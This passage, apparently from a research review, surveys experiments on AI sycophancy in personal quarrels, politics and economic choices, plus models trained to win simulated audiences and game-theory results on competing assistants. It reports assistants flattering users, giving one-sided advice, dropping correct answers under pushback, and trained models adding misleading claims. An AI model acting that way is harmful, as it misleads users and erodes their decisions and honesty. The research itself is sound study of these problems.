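| Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing version felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the assistant 8 to 9 per cent more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Their sense of being right and their willingness to make amends shifted less than in the imagined quarrels, probably because people already have firm views about their own disputes. Participants with an imagined quarrel also wrote a message to the other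 person, in which three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read an agreeing one.

The first experiment helps to separate agreement from warmth because half the replies were casual and friendly and half were neutral, whichever side they took. Tone alone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how they rated the reply or whether they would come back, which suggests that agreement was the main attraction. But someone reading a single reply about an imaginary quarrel has little need for warmth, so tone could matter more to a person who is upset.

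Participants mostly did not notice that the assistant would take their side whatever they said. In written comments on the live chat, 7 per cent of those who used the agreeing version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of those who used the critical version. In the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. People can know that advice comes from a machine without realising that the machine always approves, and most of these participants, like the naive user with the market stall, did not realise it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people can see the flattery, as they do when a friend's compliments turn out to be insincere.

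All three experiments are weakened by comparing an assistant that approved of people's behavior with one that condemned it. The figures measure the difference between the effects of the two replies, so they don't show how much effect the agreeing reply had on its own. People may have preferred it partly because the other reply told them they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

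It is also unclear how much of the agreement was false. For the live chat, the researchers chose quarrels in which reasonable people could support either side. Neither version of the assistant was told to judge the case on its merits, so the critical version misled users who had been in the right. Reddit users had judged the imagined quarrels, but their majority opinion doesn't establish who was right.

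The agreeing version was still one-sided. It raised the other person's perspective in fewer than a tenth of its messages, while the critical version did so much more often. A one-sided account of a quarrel can leave someone with a less accurate picture of it, even if nobody can say who was to blame. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) takes a different approach to the lack of a right answer, using ratings from 877 people who read conversations and judged how the chatbot behaved. Such ratings can detect fawning, but they can't show that the user ended up believing something false.

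### Choosing among three unlabelled assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) added the neutral comparison. Cheng and Lee were also on this team, so it is not a fully independent check. The paper covers five studies with 3,075 participants, and all the assistants were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views. The neutral one presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any remaining validation from its answers. Two of the studies also included a challenging assistant, which questioned the user's reasoning. All three had the same instructions about tone.

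In the choice study, 500 people each described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it for three turns with each of three assistants, without knowing how the assistants differed. The researchers called them Models A, B and C and varied the order. Afterwards, 273 participants (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic assistant as the one they would most want to continue talking to. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got 125 and 102 votes. Neither the topic nor the order made a significant difference.

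People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. People cited the usefulness of the advice about equally often whichever assistant they chose. So most people had found an assistant that seemed to understand them, and they had no particular complaint about its advice. They were not knowingly accepting worse advice for the sake of comfort.

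Two other studies in the paper suggest that people would not have asked for this beforehand. When 228 participants rated the kinds of support they wanted, they valued sympathy and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI system. Their ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly between the two. But when 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated it higher on sympathy and recognition, and about the same on practical advice. This matches the prediction from the market stall example that naive users develop a taste for flattery only after trying it.

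An assistant could make a user feel understood and still tell her that she owes her sister an apology, but none of the three assistants was instructed to do that. The sycophantic one made users feel understood and also agreed with them, and removing validation from the neutral one may have removed ordinary sympathy too. So the choice study can't show whether people would give up the agreement if they still felt understood.

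The wording of the question also matters, because people may want to keep talking to one assistant but trust another with a decision. Forty-five per cent of participants turned down the sycophantic assistant, even though they would have lost nothing by choosing it.

### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, and it kept no memory between conversations. The topics involved possibly unwise behavior, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical approval could do some harm.

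By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the assistant, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, against 0.56 in the neutral group. After each conversation, they also reported stronger intentions to act on the advice, which could be harmful when the advice was poor.

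The two groups were similar on many other outcomes. They spent about the same amount of time with other people, felt equally well understood by them, and had similar emotional well-being. They also did not differ significantly in intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one might be wrong) or in how they compared themselves with the average person. Supportive conversations with people usually bring wider benefits, but Ibrahim and colleagues found none from the sycophantic assistant.

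The negative effects on social satisfaction and on the preference for advice from friends and family were also small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation each. The satisfaction result was exploratory, though the team had registered the measure in advance. Friends may have seemed less satisfying beside an assistant that understood without effort. That seems more likely than withdrawal, since people saw others as much as before. In another of the studies, 592 people had a single conversation with one of the assistants. Those who got the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through.

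People enjoyed talking to the sycophantic assistant more than the neutral one, but surprisingly, it didn't make them measurably more certain of their views. In the market stall example, flattery is pleasant because it raises the user's confidence in her plan. The result here suggests that much of the pleasure came from having a sympathetic listener.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation about a quarrel, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral assistant. Cheng's experiments measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But Ibrahim's results suggest that part of the large gap in Cheng's experiments came from the assistant that told people they were wrong.

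### Political topics and ordinary chatbots

Rathje and colleagues ran similar experiments on politics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short discussion about gun control. Some talked to standard GPT-4o, and others to a version instructed to validate and affirm them. Later experiments covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and also used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

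According to Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic conversations left people with more extreme political views and a higher opinion of themselves. The rise in self-opinion did not appear after three weeks in Ibrahim's study, which covered personal topics and used a neutral assistant for comparison. A more extreme view can be more accurate, so the political shift alone doesn't show that anyone was misled. But under the theory, comfort should compete well with accuracy in politics.

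An assistant instructed to agree with everything might be unlike any that companies sell. To check this, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same live conversations, and both approved about as often as the experimental sycophantic version. But the earlier messages may have influenced the models, since the experimental assistants had written half of them.

Hall and Hart published a chatbot experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it for Korean readers in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots, which either validated their views, challenged them or was a popular model in its default form. Those with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging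 one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had nearly the same effects as the validating one.

This is the best evidence that findings about specially instructed assistants apply to ordinary ones. It also suggests that people could tell an enjoyable conversation from an instructive one, and that enjoyment was linked to wanting to return. But the participants only reported learning more, and nobody tested whether they later handled their relationships better. Each person also used only one chatbot, so nobody had to choose between enjoyment and learning.

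Lee concludes that chatbots became agreeable because people like agreement, and that users therefore share the responsibility. The experiment can't establish this, since it measured reactions to finished products. The link between users' preferences and chatbots' behavior depends on companies' decisions to train on user ratings, and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o is better evidence for this link.

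Real users may have more at stake than these participants did. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of these, 44 per cent had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18 per cent of those users said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey does not show how many of them would have made the same decision without the advice.

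### From a stated preference to a renewal

None of these participants paid for an assistant. Cheng and colleagues paid theirs 4 dollars for the 20-minute live study, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a median of 12 dollars an hour. The "likely to use again" score measures intention, so a 13 per cent increase in it doesn't mean 13 per cent more visits. Even a small part of the effect could matter to a company that depends on renewals, but the experiments don't show how much of the stated preference would remain if people had to pay a monthly fee.

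The three-week study is a weak test of whether customers who can leave whenever they like would stay, because participants earned a 10-dollar bonus for finishing. About 84 per cent of those with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three assistants. Some people may have found the neutral or challenging assistant tiresome but continued for the bonus. Even without a bonus, people's satisfaction with a product can differ from how much they use it, as it did in the news app experiment.

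People showed no sign of tiring of agreement. Their sense that the sycophantic assistant understood them rose over the three weeks, and faster than it did with the neutral one. A company running a three-week trial would have had no warning of any later fall in renewals. Three weeks may also be too short for the consequences of bad advice to appear, especially in a quarrel, where someone who never apologised may not learn what an apology would have changed. People get clearer feedback on decisions about money, and in an experiment on economic choices they did not want more sycophancy.

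## Thirty economic decisions: people did not want more agreement

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested sycophantic chatbots on economic decisions, such as how to split 1,000 dollars between a savings account and a share fund. People have less pride at stake in these decisions than when they ask who was to blame for a family quarrel. In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 people in the United States and gave each ten tasks, drawn at random from 30. People divided money with a stranger, worked out a tax bill, forecast the stock market, or chose how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. In 24 of the 30 tasks, their answers could affect how much they earned. The researchers took the list almost unchanged from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick tasks to suit a result.

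After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards keeping more in savings or putting more in the fund. In some tasks they then decided on their own. In others they first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or to a more sycophantic one with an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone did some tasks in each of these three ways, in random order. Half the chats used OpenAI's GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2.

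### One-sided advice that drew choices together

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices, and had another AI model record which ones the chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77 per cent. A chatbot can favour the user's side in this way without saying anything false, so the experiment mainly tested one-sidedness.

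To find out whether this advice hardened people's leanings, the researchers compared those leaning "up" (say, towards more in the fund) with those leaning "down". They defined polarisation as the gap between the two groups' average choices, in standard deviations. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. The ordinary chat shrank it by about 0.22, or a fifth. People leaning up chose 0.11 lower than they would have without the chat, and people leaning down chose 0.10 higher. If people had taken one-sided support at face value, the gap would have widened.

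| Change compared with no chat (standard deviations) | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between their beliefs about which side was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the decision, in tasks without one | +0.13 | +0.20 |

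Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's advice was informative enough to outweigh its slant. Someone who leans toward a higher choice has probably overlooked some reasons to go lower, so hearing one of them can matter more than hearing several reasons she already had in mind. For example, one participant was inclined to put little into a fund shared with two strangers. The chatbot calculated that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver, but added that the group as a whole would gain, and suggested a moderate amount. The participant put in $1.61 out of $3. The more sycophantic version told another participant with the same leaning that past experience of ungenerous people was a good guide, and that participant put in nothing. These two chats are only illustrations, but across the experiment, choices also converged less when the chatbot gave more one-sided support.

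The figure of 0.22 is probably a little high, because three of the tasks offered only two options, and any random wavering in such a task automatically narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced those choices with how sure people were of them, the gap narrowed by about 0.13. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. Only six correctly predicted that the chatbot would draw choices together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

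Converging choices are not necessarily better ones. Only seven tasks had a correct answer, and in those the ordinary chatbot reduced errors. The more sycophantic version reduced them less clearly, and its benefit was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between tasks and people.

It did make people markedly more confident. Their choices ended up about where they would have been without a chat, but both groups were surer that their own side was right. In the tasks without a correct answer, they were also more certain of their decisions than after the ordinary chat. If people valued such confidence for its own sake, they should have preferred the chatbot that gave them more of it.

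### More reassurance, slightly less demand

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and chose whether to use the same one or a different one in a later conversation. They knew that chatbots might differ in style but not that some were more sycophantic.

Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often, compared with an average of 65 per cent. The drop in repeat choices is only marginally significant, with a margin of error running from a drop of about 3 points to roughly no change. The experiment therefore can't show that extra sycophancy drove people away, but it makes more than a tiny gain in repeat choices unlikely.

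The choice of model mattered more. Participants chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than GPT-4o. If a company had replaced the ordinary GPT-4o chatbot with a more sycophantic GPT-5.2, and the two effects add up, people would have chosen the new version about 4 points more often. The change would have looked like a success in an A/B test, even though the added sycophancy made people less likely to choose the new version. OpenAI's trial of HH had the same weakness.

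Participants paid nothing to choose a chatbot, and the choice took effect for only one person in a hundred. The choice is better evidence than a star rating because it could have consequences, but it does not measure willingness to pay. Some people may also have asked for a different chatbot out of curiosity.

Even if people don't want a more sycophantic chatbot, they might turn to an ordinary one mainly when they want to hear that they are right. To test this, before participants knew whether a task would include a chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked them whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one. People wanted help more often with complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They found the chats more useful and enjoyable when they had asked for help. They did not seek help on tasks where chatting polarised them more. People who used AI at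 least weekly also converged more than less frequent users.

### Fifty-four other models

To check whether their experimental chatbot was less sycophantic than the ones companies sell, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

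The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant upward trend since 2024. Even if the small rise since then were real and continued, models would need about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot. The comparison does not cover assistants released after spring 2026.

It also relied mostly on APIs, whereas most people use an app or website with the company's own instructions added. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek the same Reddit quarrels through both routes. The consumer versions were generally more likely to validate users and soften criticism. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, clearing both sides of the same quarrel 82 per cent of the time through its API and 43 per cent on its website.

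Conlon and Schwardmann partly guarded against this problem by collecting answers from ChatGPT itself, which were about as sycophantic as those from their ordinary chatbot. They did not collect answers from other companies' products. The results from the 54 models are therefore good evidence that sycophancy is widespread and has not been rising quickly, but weaker evidence of how much of it customers encounter.

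### A preferred level of sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point", the level of validation users like best. Suppose satisfaction rises with sycophancy up to that point and then falls. A company can then gain customers by moving its assistant toward the bliss point, whether that means making it more agreeable or less. Competition brings all the assistants close to that point, and no company has a reason to go past it.

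This would rule out a race towards ever more flattery, but companies would have no commercial reason to reduce it either. Users prefer the level they enjoy, which may not be the level that leaves them with the most accurate beliefs. A company that moved towards accuracy would lose customers to rivals that did not.

However, comparing two versions of a chatbot cannot show which level of sycophancy users like most. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Their results would look the same if users' favourite level were well below today's, and in that case the market would reward companies for making their chatbots less sycophantic.

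In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The fourth, which they called "objective", was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and remain respectful.

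Participants were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5). They also trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26) and found it less respectful. As in the economic tasks, extra sycophancy did not help, and the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

In separate tests, Naveed and Fain measured how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly challenged it. The objective version ended with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60 and the most sycophantic with 9. People in the discussions never saw these failures, because the policy questions had no correct answers, so they were not knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant.

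The objective version may also have scored lower because of its manner. Its instructions changed both how readily it agreed and how it expressed disagreement, so a more tactful version might have done better. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from extra sycophancy.

The shape of the satisfaction curve matters to a company thinking of cutting back on agreement. Near a smooth peak, a small cut lowers satisfaction very little. If satisfaction is flat above today's level of agreement and drops steeply just below it, even a small cut lowers satisfaction a lot. The objective version was a large step down, validating users in 50 per cent of its answers to a standard set of social questions, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary version. Neither study tested a version halfway between them.

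### Rating answers after learning the truth

None of these experiments can separate people who enjoy agreement from people who mistake it for accuracy. Someone who thinks she is 70 per cent likely to be right must think that an answer contradicting hers has at most a 30 per cent chance of being right. So she would rate an answer that agrees with hers higher even if she cared only about accuracy.

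*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, should separate the two. The researchers plan to have 800 people in the United States answer 40 multiple-choice questions, either on English and mathematics or on political and social facts that people often get wrong. On 30 of the questions, participants see an AI answer, say how likely it is to be correct, and rate it out of five stars. The AI answer may agree or disagree with theirs and may be right or wrong, but its wording does not depend on either. Half the participants learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and the other half learn it afterwards. Their ratings affect the kind of AI answers they get, which gives them a reason to rate sincerely.

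The most informative cases are those where the participant and the AI are both wrong. The AI either repeats her mistake or makes a different one. Once she knows the truth, neither answer is useful to her, so if she still prefers the one that repeated her mistake, it must be because it agreed with her.

No results seem to have come out by early December 2026. If people stop preferring an assistant that repeats their mistake once they learn the truth, they were mistaking agreement for accuracy. Training on immediate ratings would then teach the assistant behavior that better-informed users would reject, and collecting ratings later would help. If the preference remains after they learn the truth, later ratings would not remove all of the demand for agreement. The preference could also reverse, because people may resent an assistant that confirmed their error more than one that gave them a reason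 to doubt it. Informed ratings would then reduce sycophancy. The smallest effect in a pilot was a substantial 0.62 standard deviations, according to the registration, which does not give the effect's direction.

Caprini and colleagues also plan to measure how much participants would pay for an AI that fits their own ratings. This is closer to a subscription decision than anything in the earlier experiments. If people rate agreeing answers highly but would pay almost nothing for an AI tuned to their ratings, flattery would please users without earning much. But the amounts have to be broken down by what people's ratings favoured, because someone who rates only correct answers highly may also pay a lot for an AI that fits those ratings.

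The trial also varies how often the AI agrees with participants while keeping its accuracy almost constant. The AI agrees with 45 per cent of participants' wrong answers in one group and 25 per cent in another. Ten final questions test whether people who heard more agreement overestimate how well they will do.

### If people want different amounts

An average can hide people who want opposite things. Participants chose the more sycophantic chatbot 1.5 points less often, which could mean that everyone was nearly indifferent, or that many wanted more flattery and slightly more wanted less. In the second case, a company could gain by flattering the first group more and the second group less, so the lack of demand for more sycophancy on average would not be very reassuring.

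Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying whether sycophancy can be tuned to each user. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that they distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which changes only the praise and tone. If a seller hopes her house is worth 400,000 dollars and the evidence suggests 350,000, an assistant that says 380,000 is numerically sycophantic. If it says 350,000 but compliments her garden, it is only verbally sycophantic. The team is adjusting both kinds in the AI's answers, asking people how confident they were beforehand and how much they noticed the sycophancy, and studying how these factors affect their decisions.

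A nervous new employee might benefit from more encouragement and an experienced manager from less. But the amount of encouragement that improves someone's decisions may differ from the amount that keeps them subscribed, and a company can more easily measure what keeps them subscribed. Personalisation can also increase agreement unintentionally. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

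### Why quarrels and economic choices seem to disagree

People discussing personal conflicts preferred agreement, but people making economic choices did not want more of it. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because the experiments compared different versions of an assistant.

| Experiment | Subject | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Agreeing and critical | Agreeing rated higher |
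| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | 54.6% chose sycophantic |
| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | Validating and ordinary | Nearly the same effects |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Objective and ordinary | Ordinary rated higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Sycophantic and ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic choices | More sycophantic and ordinary | Ordinary rated slightly higher |

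People clearly preferred more agreement when the alternative was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. When the alternative was an ordinary chatbot, extra agreement added little or no appeal, even for relationship problems. Every row would fit a single curve in which appeal rises with agreement up to about the level of today's chatbots, then flattens. For quarrels, agreement may also have little room to increase, because ordinary models already approve of most of what users tell them.

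The subject of the decision probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved. Their participants earned money for good answers and had little reason to feel proud or ashamed of a choice about how much water to save for a second growing season. The sums were small, but low stakes favour comfort only when there is some comfort to be had, and K, in the terms of the market stall example, was probably close to zero.

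Whether people can check the answer is a less convincing explanation. In the economic tasks, choices converged about as much when there was no correct answer as when there was one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. There was a definite rule and people could test their guesses, yet an ordinary chatbot made them less likely to find it and more confident. In such puzzles, people tend to try examples that fit their guess, and an assistant that goes along with them can supply many more, so being able to check an answer protects only people who try to prove themselves wrong.

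The votes that companies use to train assistants somewhat support the idea that self-image matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded answers from three public collections of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. It rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim. In the other two collections, which used recruited annotators, the differences for such claims were 3.4 and −2.3 points.

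People may forgive flattery more readily when it is about their own conduct than when they are paid to judge it. But the collections also differed in their questions and instructions. The two answers in Chatbot Arena also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

The same data only partly support the prediction that higher stakes make people want accuracy. As the claims became more consequential, the preference for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among crowdworkers playing the part of a user, but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena. A crowdworker loses nothing if the imaginary user's plan fails. A real user may be like the founder who can no longer get out of a company, and dread hearing about a mistake more because it would do more harm.

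## Competing assistants: models trained to win customers, and what theory predicts

In the experiments so far, people compared versions of an assistant that researchers had written in advance. But companies can keep adjusting a model towards whatever wins customers, and may end up with behaviour nobody asked for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this by training language models to win over customers, voters and social media users.

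### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou trained two small, freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a real Amazon product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, and had the model write two messages based on it, such as two sales pitches. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini using different short biographies, read both messages, commented on them and chose one. One training method taught the model to write more messages like the winner, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou told both models to stay truthful.

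The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for models that had also learned from the comments.

| Task | Model | Choices won against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
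| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

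The paper's summary overstates the trade-off. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The largest increase, 189 per cent for Qwen on social media, amounts to about 32 more misleading posts in 1,024.

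Falsehood can explain only part of the models' success. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more than an even split, while the share that were misleading rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same calculation, falsehood could explain at most about half the gain in elections and less than half of Qwen's gain on social media. Llama won more social media users while becoming more accurate. Unless GPT-4o missed many falsehoods, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

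### How far the simulated audience stands in for people

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one each from the trained and untrained Llama models, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the simulated result. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted which sales pitches people prefer. The comparison didn't test voters or social media users, and nobody spent money or received a product.

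The harm depended on how the researchers described the simulated people. When they replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, the trained models still won over the audience. On average, misleading sales pitches rose by 18 per cent but election disinformation did not rise. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. A company's actual customers could therefore push a model towards more or less falsehood than either simulation did.

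Few of these falsehoods were comforting in the sense used here. Being told falsely that a watch case is silicone, for example, doesn't make buyers feel better about themselves. The election messages come closer. The share that were populist rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama, and one candidate's vague praise of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". Voters who already feared the left might enjoy that attack, but the experiment didn't measure what the simulated voters believed beforehand.

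It also left out much of what happens in a market. During training, each model's drafts competed only with each other, so this resembles training on user ratings more than rivalry between companies. The audience saw the messages without the source material and never met the seller again. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could check claims and punish fabrication.

### When rivals' biases cancel out

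Economic theory gives a more hopeful prediction. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that several biased assistants can together serve a user as well as a single assistant fully aligned with her interests.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between drugs A and B. A is right for half of her patients and B for the other half, but she can't tell which patients need which drug. Each drug's maker offers an assistant that can tell. The doctor's payoff is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each maker gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its own drug. The maker of A would therefore rather have her prescribe A to everyone, for an average of 2.5, than always prescribe correctly, for an average of 2.

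If both assistants always recommend their own maker's drug, and the doctor follows A's assistant, she is right half the time and the maker of B gets only 0.5. If B's assistant switches to truthful advice, the doctor does better by using it, the maker of B gets 2, and the maker of A can't win her back with biased advice.

This works because the makers' biases cancel out. One of them always gets the bonus of 2, so the average of their payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 1. Whenever she does worse than she would with the truth, that average is lower too, so at least one maker would gain by offering her the truth.

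In general, let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of k companies. The market alignment condition requires weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that, for every action and every set of facts,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted blend of the companies' interests must come within ε of the user's own. In the example, both weights are ½, c is −1 and ε is 0. If the user tries every assistant and picks the best one for her, she ends up within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. This holds in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no company could gain by changing only its own assistant.

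The condition fails when companies share a bias. Suppose each maker earned the bonus whenever the doctor prescribed any drug instead of recommending rest. Every blend would then include a preference for prescribing, and neither maker would gain by telling her that a patient needs no drug. Companies that all profit from longer conversations or more expensive plans may share such a bias.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on opinion surveys and found that a blend of several language models' answers matched individual people better than any one model's answers did. The models' opinions therefore differ enough to be useful in combination, but this doesn't show that the companies' commercial interests differ in the same way.

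### If the user also wants comfort

In this theory, a belief matters only for the action it leads to, so comfort has no value. Giving comfort a value changes the theory's prediction differently for sophisticated and naive users.

A sophisticated user knows how each assistant behaves, so she can choose the one that gives her the best combination of comfort and good decisions. If the companies' interests can be blended to match her payoff from both, the same proof applies, and competition would give her what she wants, which may be less than the whole truth. In the market stall example, she might get the tactful assistant that answers "I have doubts" to every bad plan and a few good ones.

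The argument fails for a naive user because it assumes she knows which assistant serves her best. Suppose K, the value of complete confidence in her plan, is $200. Counting comfort and money together, the truthful assistant is worth $200 to her on average and the flattering one $150. But if her trial ends before the market opens, she has experienced only the comfort, which averages $100 with the truthful assistant and $200 with the flattering one. She therefore picks the flattering one and is worse off on average. She would make the same choice at any positive K, as long as she chose before the losses arrived.

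Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a user who makes optimal use of the assistants and draws correct conclusions from what they tell her. The companies in their analysis also care only about what she does, whereas a real company earns money when she subscribes, so it has another reason to offer whatever she will choose, whether that is good advice or flattery. But even naive users may not keep rewarding more flattery, since the people Conlon and Schwardmann tested slightly disliked extra sycophancy.

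### A different answer for every user

Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same report for all its readers, an assistant can answer each user differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can help users who choose well.

Suppose two investors would each benefit from the same information and would leave their money in a safe account without it. Company 1 gets 0.25 if investor 1 makes the right investment and 0.75 if investor 2 stays in the safe account. Company 2's interests are the reverse. If each company must give both investors the same answer, it earns 0.25 by revealing the truth and 0.75 by withholding it, so both companies withhold it. If the companies can answer each investor privately, company 1 gains 0.25 by informing investor 1, whatever investor 2 does, and company 2 gains the same by informing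 investor 2, so both investors learn the truth.

Each company ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.75, because its rival has informed the investor it wanted to keep in the safe account. A company that stayed silent would not prevent this and would lose the 0.25 too. The general result requires each company's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff to be a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. Company j's payoff is λⱼ₁Fⱼ₁ + … + λⱼₙFⱼₙ plus a constant, where Fⱼᵢ depends only on user i's action and the facts. User i's payoff is w₁ᵢF₁ᵢ + … + wₖᵢFₖᵢ plus a constant. No weight is negative, and both equations need hold only approximately. Every user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies know.

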